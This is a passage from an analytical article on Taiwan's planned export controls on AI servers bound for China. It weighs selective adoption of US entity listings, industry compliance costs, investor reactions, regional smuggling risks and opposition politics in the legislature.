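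A more moderate objection is that Taiwan should not automatically adopt every new American listing of restricted companies. A Taiwan-based researcher made this argument, but also said that Taiwan should review the entities Washington listed before 2022 to close gaps in its own controls, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). There is a good case for this position. American listings serve American foreign policy and can change with it, so a copied rule can soon become outdated, as Washington's quick reversal on Nvidia's H20 shows. A Taiwanese company that loses a customer also deserves a reason its own government has examined.

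The drawback of selective adoption is that a company Washington has just listed could keep buying in Taiwan until officials there finished their review. The delay would matter little for AI servers if the planned controls covered every buyer in China, listed or not. It would matter more for goods below the performance threshold and for front companies in other countries.

Bloomberg reported in June that leaders in Taipei had also expressed discomfort about restricting the industry that made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. After the South African episode, the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests. Taiwan's value as a supplier depends partly on customers trusting that it will not cut them off in a political dispute. The planned controls are easier to defend on this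 ground than those on South Africa, because they would apply to goods that already need an American licence and would not punish a country over an unrelated quarrel. That defence would weaken if Taiwan later restricted goods that the United States allows.

Businesses' worries have mostly reached the public through unnamed sources. Global Times, which has an interest in stressing opposition to the plan, cited a report in Taiwan's United Daily News in which industry insiders said a ban was "bound to increase corporate compliance costs". A ban would raise those costs, mainly for brands with many small customers, but a permit system could reduce the burden by exempting established buyers. Investors also reacted to the June report. Gigabyte's shares fell as much as 3.2% and Asus's as much as 4.4% in early trading on 10 June, more than the wider market, according to The Straits Times.

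华侨网 raises a regional version of the same concern, that Taiwan could become isolated if its neighbours did not adopt similar controls. By June Malaysia had not published detailed rules to carry out its promise to Washington, and Singapore planned no special controls on AI chips, so smugglers could move their business to those countries. But many of the servers they want ship from factories in Taiwan, and since November the United States has required a licence to send them to either country.

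The positions of Taiwan's main business associations and opposition parties on the October plan are unclear. The opposition's position could decide how far the controls go, because the Kuomintang and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together hold a majority in the legislature. The ministry can add AI servers to the control list without their votes, but it would probably need those votes to punish resale from a third country.
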